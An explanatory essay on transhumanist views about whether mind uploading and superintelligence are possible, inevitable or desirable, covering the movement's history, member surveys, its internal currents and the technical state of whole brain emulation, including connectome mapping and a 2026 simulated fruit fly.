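# Transhumanist views on mind uploading and superintelligence: possible, inevitable or desirable?

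## What are transhumanism, mind uploading and superintelligence?

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome basic limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. It is also the name of a loose international movement that took shape around 1990. The movement has paid particular attention to mind uploading and superintelligence. Mind uploading is moving or copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field. Neither exists today. People disagree about whether they are possible, inevitable or desirable, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three.

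Humanity+, the movement's central organisation, defines transhumanism in *What is Transhumanism?* (Chislenko, More, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), better known as the Transhumanist FAQ. The definition describes a movement that affirms the "possibility and desirability" of using reason to radically improve human life, especially by developing technologies that would end ageing and enhance people's mental and physical abilities, and by giving everyone access to them. A posthuman is a being whose capacities greatly exceed those any present human can have, but the term does not imply that humans have died out. A transhumanist is someone who advocates transhumanism and does not claim to be more than human already.

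In the opening essay of More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), the philosopher Max More suggests reading the word "transhumanism" in two ways. As "trans-humanism", it continues Enlightenment humanism, with its trust in reason, science and human effort. As "transhuman-ism", it departs from that humanism, which tried to improve people through education and culture, because transhumanists also want to change human biology.

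### From Huxley to Humanity+

The biologist Julian Huxley, first director-general of UNESCO, used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the belief that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, with "man remaining man". In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) says this was probably the word's first appearance. According to More, Huxley never built a philosophy on the word, and the later movement coined it again independently.

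For the next thirty years the ideas appeared mostly in science fiction and among small groups devoted to single causes, such as space settlement or cryonics (freezing the newly dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them). In 1988 More, who had changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder to keep improving, started *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow. His 1990 essay in the magazine set out a philosophy under the name "transhumanism". An email list and an Extropy Institute soon followed. The Extropians named themselves after "extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy, meaning a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Their politics were at first plainly libertarian.

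Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and to be academically respectable, which meant losing what some critics saw as the cultishness of earlier gatherings. Its two founding documents were the FAQ and *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), a much shorter statement of principles by 22 named authors. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It later renamed itself Humanity+, and its board adopted the present text of the Declaration in March 2009.

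The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought these ideas to a wider public in his books, especially *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The singularity is a predicted period when technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Kurzweil bases his prediction on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each advance speeds up the next. According to More, Kurzweil is the best-known maker of predictions in the field, but no specific prediction is essential to transhumanism. Readers who know the movement only through Kurzweil's books could easily miss this.

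### How uploading and superintelligence would work, and how they connect

In Bostrom's history, uploading starts with technicians scanning a particular brain in enough detail to reconstruct its network of neurons, perhaps by cutting the brain into thin slices and imaging them with powerful microscopes. They combine this map with computational models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a supercomputer runs the result. This is usually called a whole brain emulation, meaning a computer model detailed enough to behave as that particular brain does. If everything worked, the mind would carry on as software, with its memory and personality intact, in a robot body or a virtual world.

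According to the Transhumanist FAQ, the scan would probably have to record how strong each connection between neurons is and how stable that strength is over time, as well as which neurons are connected. It would perhaps also need the levels of neurotransmitters and hormones. The FAQ also describes a slower route, in which surgeons replace one neuron at a time with an implant or an outside simulation until the whole cortex is artificial. Some methods would destroy the original brain, while others would leave it alive beside its copy.

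Uploading in the full sense requires that the emulation have a mind and that this mind be that of the person scanned. According to More, most transhumanists accept some form of functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do and not on what they are made of. Many also lean towards patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern continues. Someone can reject either view and still think that brain emulation will one day work as a technology.

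The FAQ defines superintelligence as surpassing humans in almost every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that beat everybody at chess and mathematics but was hopeless at the rest would not qualify. It also distinguishes weak superintelligence, a human-type intellect running very fast, from strong superintelligence, which would be qualitatively more intelligent. No amount of speed would give a dog's brain human intelligence, and there may be kinds of intelligence as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's.

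Uploading could lead to superintelligence. An upload is software, so it would run faster on a faster machine. At a thousand times the speed of a brain, it would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. The FAQ counts this as weak superintelligence, which may be generous. Speeding up a mediocre physicist would not immediately make him a better one, though he might improve with years of study available every day. Programmers could also try to improve the upload, which would probably be easier to alter than living tissue, and the end result would be a greatly upgraded version of one particular person.

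Superintelligence could also lead to uploading, through nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build and take apart objects atom by atom. According to the FAQ, superintelligent machines would speed up the development of nanotechnology, and mature nanotechnology would probably make uploading possible, since it could disassemble a brain and record where everything was. This route is weaker than the one from uploading to superintelligence because it depends on another technology that nobody has, and on the superintelligence (or whoever controls it) choosing to upload anyone.

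Either mind uploading or superintelligence could also arrive without the other. A machine might learn from experience as an infant does, using rules copied from brains in general rather than from a particular brain, or its designers might use methods that produce something quite unlike a brain. Many who expect superintelligence think it will come through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines. That loop could start without anyone having been uploaded.

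### Possible, inevitable, desirable

Something can be possible but never happen, inevitable but bad, or desirable but impossible. For example, a town could build a second bridge but may never do so because nobody will pay for it. Its old bridge will eventually wear out, though nobody wants it to. Everyone would like a bridge that never wore out, but no engineer can build one. However, anything inevitable must also be possible. Anyone who argues that mind uploading is inevitable must therefore show that it is possible, and any reason to doubt that brains can be emulated is also a reason to doubt that uploading is inevitable.

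"Inevitable" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that something will happen whatever anyone does, as a bridge will age, or that it will happen unless people prevent it, as a bridge will fall unless somebody repairs it or pulls it down. People who call superintelligence inevitable may mean either. If they mean the first, people can only prepare for it. The second claim is much easier to defend, but it allows that people could stop superintelligence, so a forecaster who relies on it should give some reason why they won't.

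"Desirable" needs dividing as well, according to who gets the benefit. Suppose the town does build its second bridge:

- It is good for the drivers who choose to use it.
- It may or may not be good for the people who live there now, some of whom keep shops beside the old bridge and will lose their passing trade.
- A planner might also count, on equal terms, families who will exist only because the new bridge let the town grow. That is to ask whether the bridge is good from no one's point of view in particular.

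Uploading could be desirable by one test and not by another. It might be wonderful for a dying woman who chooses it, but bad for most people now alive if, as the FAQ warns, uploads could copy themselves so fast that resources ran short. A future full of happy digital minds might still be impersonally good, even if nobody now living had any part in it. Defenders of a person-affecting view would not accept impersonal good as a reason for anything, because they count only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do.

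### The three claims in the movement's own documents

The official texts commit transhumanists to less than one might expect about what is possible. The Declaration doesn't name uploading or superintelligence, and the closest it comes is a reference to the well-being of "any future artificial intellects". It describes "possible scenarios" in which human life becomes far better, and others in which people lose most or all of what they value. This wording is broad enough that the Mormon Transhumanist Association, in *Humanity Plus and the Transhumanist Declaration*, affirms the Declaration as convergent with Mormon teaching on eternal progression.

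The FAQ makes the bolder claim that the vast majority of transhumanists expect superintelligence within a hundred years, but it cites no survey. Much of its text was written before 2005, since it describes a supercomputer due that year as still to come. It also notes that some transhumanists doubt uploading is possible at all.

In *What is Transhumanism?*, an essay separate from the FAQ, Bostrom (1998) lists radical prospects that include superintelligent machines, uploading and the extinction of intelligent life. The "Technology Postulate" is the hypothesis that several of these, or other equally profound changes, will become feasible within about seventy years. Bostrom calls it falsifiable and says that transhumanists often presuppose it. Because it requires only several such changes, the postulate could hold even if uploading never became feasible. Seven years later Bostrom wrote that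 transhumanism does not depend on the feasibility of such radical technologies, since genetic engineering, memory drugs and anti-ageing medicine could together transform human life.

The documents are least consistent about inevitability. More rejects it outright, writing that transhumanists inherit from the Enlightenment a belief in the possibility and desirability of progress, "not its inevitability". In the FAQ, the chance to become posthuman is "almost inevitable" in the long run if civilisation continues to prosper, and many people will then take it "unless forcibly prevented". This is a milder, conditional sense of the word, and the condition may not be met. The FAQ also calls it "unduly optimistic" to put the chance that an existential disaster (extinction, or the permanent crippling of humanity's potential) comes first at less than 20 per cent. On those figures, the near-inevitable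 future has at best about a four in five chance. Other answers come closer to the strong sense, such as one stating that only an abrupt reversal of current trends could prevent the expected changes from happening in the twenty-first century.

In *Transhumanist Declaration*, an email of 8 April 1998 announcing the new Declaration, Bostrom (1998) proposed changing his one-sentence definition of transhumanism from a claim about what we can and should do to a prediction. Until then, his definition had been that "we can and should use technology" to overcome our biological limitations. After reading a rival version by the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg, he proposed saying instead that the human condition "will be dramatically transformed by technology". Sandberg had written only that the human condition "can be improved". Bostrom gave no argument for the change from "can" to "will", and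 he may not have thought a line meant for conversation needed one.

The documents are firmest about the desirability of enhancement when it benefits the person who chooses it. Baily and colleagues favour "wide personal choice" about enhancement, and the FAQ says competent adults are usually the best judges of their own good. It adds that whether a given transhumanist would want to upload depends on the conditions of life as an upload and on the alternatives. In *The Transhumanist Manifesto* (1983, last revised in 2020), Vita-More goes further and calls enhancement of the body and brain "essential to prevail", which leaves less room for people who would rather not be enhanced.

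The FAQ also argues for the interests of everyone now alive. It says that people are not disposable and that the aim is to give existing and future humans an option, not to replace them with superior beings. About 150,000 people die each day, so a week's delay in life-extending technology would mean roughly a million lives lost, and the FAQ concludes that some fields should advance as fast as possible. On humanity's long-term future, though, it says that a badly designed superintelligence could cause our extinction, and it recommends minimising existential risk as a rule of thumb. It suggests that speed and safety may be compatible, partly because a well-made superintelligence could help to reduce other dangers. But where safety takes time, following the rule means that people who are old or ill now must wait for a technology they may not live to use.

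## How far do transhumanists agree with one another?

A few dozen people wrote the movement's founding documents. In surveys, ordinary transhumanists widely agree that enhancement would be good but remain divided over the singularity. The surveys show very little about whether transhumanists think uploading is possible or inevitable, because most of the questions were about other topics.

### Who answered

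The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005 and received more than 1,100 replies. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes 2007) lists the ten statements that drew the most agreement. Ninety-five per cent believed that people have a right to use technology to extend their abilities, 92 per cent thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 80 per cent thought the same of living for hundreds of years. None of the ten statements mentions a singularity. Hughes wanted statements that people could use to test whether they were transhumanists, and 96 per cent of respondents agreed with at least half of the ten. Because the list includes only the most popular statements, it makes the movement look more united than a random set of questions would.

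The association ran a third survey in 2007, and three other groups of transhumanists answered questionnaires in 2012 and 2013. The largest, the Terasem survey, was named after the organisation that paid for it and drew 818 replies between 10 and 18 July 2012. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, explains that it spread through the social media accounts of two well-connected enthusiasts, a feature in a transhumanist magazine and a notice on a website. The editor of another site declined to link to it because of concerns about privacy and method. All the respondents defined themselves as transhumanists.

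In 2013 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank Hughes and Bostrom founded in 2005, surveyed its audience and received just over 400 replies. About half of the respondents called themselves technoprogressives, meaning they want enhancement technologies to be democratically controlled and fairly shared. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *2013 Member Survey Results Summary* (2014) reports that 96 of its 379 members took part in that year's survey.

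The respondents to every survey were self-selected. Three quarters of the Mormon association's members did not reply, and neither did most of the roughly 3,000 people who belonged to the World Transhumanist Association in 2005. The Terasem survey asked 49 questions about immortality and the far future, and people willing to answer them are probably keener on the subject than those who aren't. About nine in ten respondents were men in 2007, in 2012 and among IEET's technoprogressives in 2013. That may reflect the whole movement or only its most active members.

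### What they said about uploading

All four groups answered a question about uploading. In the Terasem survey, people rated the appeal of several ways of extending life, including two kinds of uploading, or "mindfiling" (Pellissier, 2012, *"MindFile-Uploaded-into-Cyborg" is our Favorite Life-Extending Option, claim 800+ Transhumanists*). The Mormon result comes from *What is a Mormon Transhumanist?* (Cannon, 2014), which gives no percentage.

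| Survey | Replies | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association, 2004–05 | More than 1,100 | Would you consider uploading if it was "the only way you could continue as a conscious person"? | 78% yes |
| Terasem, 2012 | 804 to this question | How appealing is uploading into a cyborg? | 51.9% "very appealing", 5.7% "unappealing" |
| IEET, 2013 | Just over 400 | "I would have my mind copied to computers", on the same condition as in 2004–05 | 73% of technoprogressives and 43% of others agreed |
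| Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2013 | 96 | Would you consider mind uploading? (paraphrase) | Most would |

The 78 per cent who said yes do not necessarily believe that uploading is possible. Respondents were asked to suppose that it works, that they would still be there afterwards, and that they would otherwise cease to exist as conscious people, so somebody who thinks uploading is impossible could answer yes without contradiction. They also only had to say that they would "consider" it. On those terms, it is perhaps surprising that about a fifth did not say yes.

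IEET's wording was a little more demanding, since it asked people what they would do and called the process copying. Across both halves of the sample, about 57 per cent agreed. IEET's audience included many people who were not transhumanists, so this result doesn't show that enthusiasm had fallen since 2005. Uploading was unusually divisive among respondents. The gap of 30 percentage points between technoprogressives and everyone else was wider than the gap on freezing the dead, cloning or letting parents choose their children's intelligence.

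The Terasem answers suggest that people wanted a new body more than a life inside a computer. Uploading into a cyborg had an average rating of 4.12 and uploading into a fresh body 4.01, while "virtual existence" averaged 3.52. In many of the 128 written comments, respondents asked for repair of their existing body, which was not on the list. Respondents also disagreed about what uploading would achieve. One took the patternist view, not caring about the medium "so long as the pattern continues", while another thought an upload would be "just a copy of your mind". A third saw no potential for life extension in any of the listed technologies and dismissed most of them as "silly speculation" but still answered, so the ratings of appeal evidently include some from people who do not believe the technologies are feasible.

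Religious transhumanists seem open to uploading too. Most of the Mormon association's respondents believed in God, and most would consider uploading. Religion may matter more outside the movement. Hughes cites a 2005 pilot study by William Bainbridge of 430 people, about a hundred of them transhumanists. A third of atheists and agnostics in the study supported uploading, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of firm believers in God.

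Only one of these polls included direct questions about inevitability. In *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, Treder (2009) describes asking IEET's readers whether uploading is "bound to happen" and whether a singularity is "certain to occur before the middle of this century". Treder at first reported that very few agreed, but withdrew the figures after a reader pointed out that the polling software showed how often people had picked each statement relative to the others, not what share of readers agreed with it. The polls therefore provide no usable figure for how many transhumanists think uploading is inevitable.

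### What they said about the singularity

In the 2007 survey, almost a third of the World Transhumanist Association's respondents expected emerging technologies to cause an "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, takes "cataclysmic" to mean harmful and concludes that a large minority were happy to promote technologies they expected to do great damage. Some respondents may have meant that, but others may have read the word as "sudden and enormous", which is how many people describe a singularity they look forward to. Reynolds also notes that only 46 per cent thought humans and posthumans could live together in one society, and infers that a majority foresaw serious conflict. This inference is shaky because some of the other 54 per cent may have been unsure.

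Five years later, 56.5 per cent of the Terasem respondents predicted "accelerating progress, then Singularity" within the next 50 to 100 years. A quarter expected slow progress, 14 per cent expected humans to spread through the solar system or the galaxy, and just under 4 per cent expected extinction. The Terasem question allowed much more time than the earlier one and did not use the word "cataclysmic", so the higher figure does not show that belief in a singularity had nearly doubled. The Terasem answers also overlapped, since a singularity might be followed by space settlement or extinction, but people could apparently choose only one.

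The 2013 survey gives the best evidence of how transhumanists divide over singularitarianism. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reports that almost half of IEET's respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent. A quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither. About one in three of the transhumanists was therefore indifferent or hostile to singularitarianism.

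It is less clear what the supporters meant by "singularitarianism". The survey listed it among other movements, such as environmentalism and trade unions, and Hughes does not mention a definition. Kurzweil counts as a singularitarian anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, while others reserve the word for people who work to bring one about. Only 52 per cent of supporters agreed that emerging technologies would cause abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31 per cent of other respondents. Hughes also points out that some singularitarians are sure that any singularity except the kind they favour would be a disaster.

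All these figures are more than a decade old and predate systems such as ChatGPT, which made advanced AI a familiar subject. No later survey of transhumanists seems to have repeated the questions. *Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed* (Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,840 people, but these were students and fans of anime, animal characters or *Star Wars*. The researchers found no agreed way of measuring transhumanist views, so they devised the *Transhumanist Orientation Scale*. One item on the scale is that people should "upload one's mind to a supercomputer before death", which is a much stronger claim than being willing to consider it oneself.

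The newest evidence from transhumanists themselves comes from interviews. Jeffrey (2025), in *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, argues that transhumanism is flexible enough for very different people to organise under one name, but that this flexibility also makes it fragment. This fits the surveys well, although interviews cannot show how many people hold each view.

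### The main currents

Transhumanists disagree more obviously about politics than about technology. The Terasem respondents were 33 per cent liberal, 27 per cent libertarian, 17 per cent socialist and 16 per cent moderate. Pellissier found that politics was the only subject on which no group came near a majority. Three currents within the movement also differ on what is possible, inevitable and desirable.

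The Extropians of the 1990s were confident that nanotechnology would make uploading possible, and they welcomed it for anyone who wanted it. Many expected a complete break with the existing social order before long. But they also blamed government regulation for slowing science down, so they did not believe that progress would come whatever anyone did. More's rejection of inevitability is therefore consistent with extropian politics. The Extropians faded as an organised group in the 2000s, and many of their ideas passed into Humanity+.

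Singularitarians put superintelligence first and tend to regard human enhancement as secondary, since a machine that can redesign itself should soon surpass any enhanced brain. They agree that superintelligence is possible, and most have expected it by about 2050. They differ on whether it is inevitable. Kurzweil argues that the underlying trends have continued through wars and depressions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who published a set of singularitarian principles in 2000, described the singularity as something its supporters should work towards. He at first wanted to hasten it, but within months of co-founding an institute to do so, he began to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be benevolent. His branch of singularitarianism has since treated superintelligence as desirable only if its makers can first ensure that it is friendly.

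Technoprogressives accept much of the same forecast. Hughes finds rapid advances in AI and uploading plausible, and 63 per cent of IEET's technoprogressives supported singularitarianism. But Hughes thinks singularitarians overestimate the chance of a sudden leap to superintelligence. He expects the effects of technology to build up more gradually, so that voters and governments can influence them. Technoprogressives think a good result depends on public policy that makes the technology safe and shares out its benefits.

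Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, disagreement about the danger from AI has cut across these currents. *Transhumanism and AI Toward Prosperity or Extinction*, an essay by a sympathiser with the technoprogressives, describes five positions. One group thinks the risk of extinction is low, and it includes Ben Goertzel, whom the essay identifies as president of Humanity+. A second thinks the risk is high but worth taking, a third wants to accelerate regardless, and a fourth holds that machines may rightly succeed us (successionism). The fifth wants to slow or stop the development of advanced AI. The essay places Bostrom and Yudkowsky in this last group, but it includes Bostrom because of his early work on existential risk, which is not the same as a call to stop. The essay does not count how many people hold each position, and several of the people it names are technology executives who may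 not consider themselves transhumanists.

### Hughes's case against waiting for the singularity

In the 2013 essay, Hughes argues that treating the singularity as destiny discourages political effort. If a greater-than-human intelligence will soon arrive and solve all our problems, redistributing wealth or cutting carbon emissions means sacrificing now for benefits that will come anyway. The only project worth much effort is then a quick and successful singularity. Hughes compares people who reason this way to religious believers who expect soon to be "in the Kingdom of Heaven".

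Hughes replies that the sudden rescue probably won't come. If change is gradual, its results will depend on laws and institutions, and people who sit out today's political arguments will have less say in those results. For instance, if machines take most jobs, people will still need an income. Hughes doubts that technology will painlessly supply one, and thinks securing one may require fighting now over welfare, austerity and taxation. Efforts to control dangerous AI would likewise build on present disputes about cyber-warfare and the regulation of technological risk. Some of the choices would be unpleasant. An off-switch for the internet might contain a dangerous AI, but it would also help governments that want to silence their citizens.

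This is a good argument against anyone who thinks a singularity is both certain to come and certain to be good, though Hughes concedes that such people may be a minority of singularitarians. Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming but could turn out terribly has a strong reason to act. Hughes's complaint about these people is that they put their hopes in building a friendly machine when they should be working on law and regulation.

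The survey supports the argument less than one might expect. Hughes reports that all the left-wingers who were not transhumanists were indifferent or opposed to singularitarianism. But hardly anyone in the sample backed singularitarianism without also backing transhumanism, so non-transhumanists of any politics would have given much the same answers. Among the radical left, 58 per cent supported singularitarianism, compared with 45 per cent of everybody else. Hughes suggests, perhaps rightly, that revolutionaries have long found the idea of a sudden break attractive, but revolutionaries have not given up on politics. Testing the argument would require comparing how much believers in a singularity and similar non-believers vote, campaign or donate, and Hughes gives no such comparison.

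Treder quotes a complaint, made in the announcement of a 2009 talk by the futurist Jamais Cascio, that leading proponents of the singularity describe the future in terms of computing power and leave out politics and culture. These are among the things most likely to shape an intelligence explosion, so a forecast of the singularity that omits them may be wrong.

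## Could a human mind be run on a computer?

The surveys asked transhumanists to suppose that uploading works. Whether it could work is largely a question for neuroscientists, who disagree. Nobody has shown that the laws of physics forbid uploading, but researchers have not built a faithful emulation of any animal's brain, even that of a worm with about 300 neurons.

"Emulation" is a stricter term than "simulation". In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) say that a simulation only has to produce the same results as the original, while an emulation has to do so through the same internal process, at some chosen level of detail. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions,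 but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

A brain in state x(t) that receives input I moves to its next state by some rule f, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own rule F simulates the brain if its outputs match the brain's to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. No model could track a brain exactly for long, since even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise. The emulation's behaviour would then be possible for the original brain, but might not match what that brain would actually have done.

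### From a brain to a running program

Uploading starts with preserving the brain. One method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, fixes the tissue chemically and then cools it for storage. It keeps the connections between neurons and probably most of the molecules, but all electrical activity stops. Long-term memories apparently don't consist of continuous activity, because surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains fall electrically silent, and the patients' memories and personalities survive with little change. According to the article *Structural brain preservation*, short-term memory probably depends on more fleeting states that current methods may not be able to preserve. An upload might therefore not remember the last moments before preservation.

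A machine then cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs them. The pictures show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, but little about which molecules are present. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under a light microscope, and can also label particular proteins.

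Next, software follows each neuron from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Correction has been the expensive part. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. Costs are falling quickly, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, and the latest AI tools make far fewer errors. Even so, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion.

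The connections alone don't reveal how strongly each one acts or when a given neuron will fire. Researchers must either record the living brain before it is preserved or infer these facts from the shape and chemistry of the preserved cells. Zanichelli and colleagues call the inference an unsolved problem, and it is probably the hardest step for a human brain, because nobody can record one in anything like enough detail.

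Programmers then choose a model of the neuron. A simple one, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up incoming signals, lets the total drain away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and calculate the electric currents in each. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the programmers would need to know only the state of every part and the rules by which the parts affect one another, not how the whole brain thinks.

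Finally, the emulation needs a body, either a robot or a simulated one in a virtual world. People who lose sensation and movement develop mental difficulties within days, so an emulation could not go without a body for long. Sandberg and Bostrom think a convincing virtual world would need only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to emulate the brain. The spinal cord may cause more trouble, because it learns too. If the team scanned only the brain and attached a standard spinal cord, the upload might spend months of its own time paralysed while the brain and cord adapted to each other.

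### How large is the human task?

The answer depends on how much detail the emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom made these rough estimates in 2008 for a human brain running at normal speed:

| Level of detail | What the computer keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | 100 million groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
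| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in 10¹⁵ compartments | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Metabolome | As above, plus the main chemicals in each compartment | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| Proteome | As above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

Most of the experts at the workshop expected the right level of detail for an emulation to lie somewhere from spiking neurons to the metabolome. Emulating the metabolome requires 125 times as much memory and ten million times as much computation as emulating spiking neurons.

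*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates on its accompanying website that a human-scale model would need 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations per second. This is less memory than the roadmap allowed for spiking neurons, but ten times the computation. Such figures are uncertain. For a mouse, the website's estimate of the computation is at least fifty times the report's. The raw images of a human brain would take up two to three billion terabytes before compression, far more than the finished emulation.

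Size alone has not been the obstacle for some time. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich used 27 ordinary processors to simulate a network with the roadmap's assumed numbers of neurons and connections for a human brain. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. To save memory, the program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them, so it could not have held a particular person's wiring. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for scanning were most likely to hold the field back. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider the shortage of brain data the more fundamental limit.

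### What researchers have mapped and recorded

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, in about ten versions | About half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, correction under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons |
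| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

The fly's brain is the size of a poppy seed. According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, mapping it took hundreds of scientists and a worldwide group of proofreaders six years, even with AI tools, and researchers expect a mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. The cubic millimetre of mouse brain contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and teams are now working on volumes ten times as large. In the human sample, people have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

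In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system, including its links with the body. The map complicates the usual plan of emulating only the brain, because much of the control of behaviour seems to be spread over local circuits, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that emulating the brain and some parts of the body would be enough. That may still be true, but a good deal of the body could turn out to be needed.

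Recording brain activity is further behind than mapping brain structure, and the gap may widen. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and the most complete recordings are usually too slow to catch individual firings. Researchers can image a preserved brain for years, but they have to record from living animals, where instruments can reach only so many cells without doing harm. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can hope to measure both, and applying the rules to mammals. Nobody yet knows how well rules learned from flies would apply to humans.

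### The simulated fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, attracted wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* shows how grandly the company presented it. The company's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims.

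The wiring came from a real fly brain, which other scientists had already mapped from electron microscope images. The map has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Software had inferred which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. The simulated neurons were simple integrate-and-fire models. The body came from another group's published model, with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds the program updated the brain, moved the body accordingly and sent the new sensory signals back to the brain.

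Eon's engineers had to invent most of the link between brain and body. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the muscles. Eon used only a few outputs, including two neurons for turning and one for walking speed, and chose by hand how strongly each should affect movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate how real flies walk, controlled the legs. The model also had a visual system, but Eon describes its activity as "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affected the fly's behaviour.

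So the measured wiring produced the decision to groom or eat, but not the lifelike walk. An earlier version of the brain model, without a body, had already produced the grooming and feeding responses. The virtual fly lacked hunger, hormones and learning, all of which change how a real fly responds. Eon itself warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does.

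Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers used a network based on a worm's connectome to steer a virtual fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents this as a warning about deep learning, which can make a body move convincingly even when the brain attached to it belongs to another species. A convincing video is therefore very poor evidence of a correct brain model. The result doesn't refute Eon's work, though, because Eon chose its output neurons based on experiments with real flies.

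Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum for calling something a brain emulation: nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, varied cell types, at least simple spiking neurons, and realistic timing. Eon's brain model comes fairly close. However, a model can meet this standard and still predict a brain's behaviour badly, as they point out. (One of them, Philip Shiu, also worked on the Eon fly and owns shares in the company.)

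The Eon fly showed only behaviour that flies are born with, but a person who wanted to be uploaded would care more about what makes one brain different from another. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a much better test for uploading, which is to train an animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation remembers the training.

### Is a wiring map detailed enough?

Uploading depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that events at a large scale do not depend on the details at a much smaller one. A programmer can predict what a computer will calculate without following the currents in its chips, but nobody can predict the large movements of turbulent water without modelling the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no suitable scale below which details could be ignored.

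There are good reasons to think that emulating a mind would require more detail than a map of the brain's wiring. The brain uses more than 200 known neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond and affect mood, learning and perception. Some signals bypass the synapses and spread through the fluid between cells, and dopamine from one synapse may be detectable 20 micrometres away. Glial cells, which biologists long regarded as mere support for neurons, can also excite and inhibit neurons. Including glial cells in full could increase the storage an emulation needs tenfold.

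The roundworm C. elegans is the most awkward case for optimists. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated its brain. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem at the McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram "alone does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain". That seems right, but researchers also lack good recordings of how the worm's tiny neurons behave, so we can't tell from the failure which missing details matter or whether they are hard to get.

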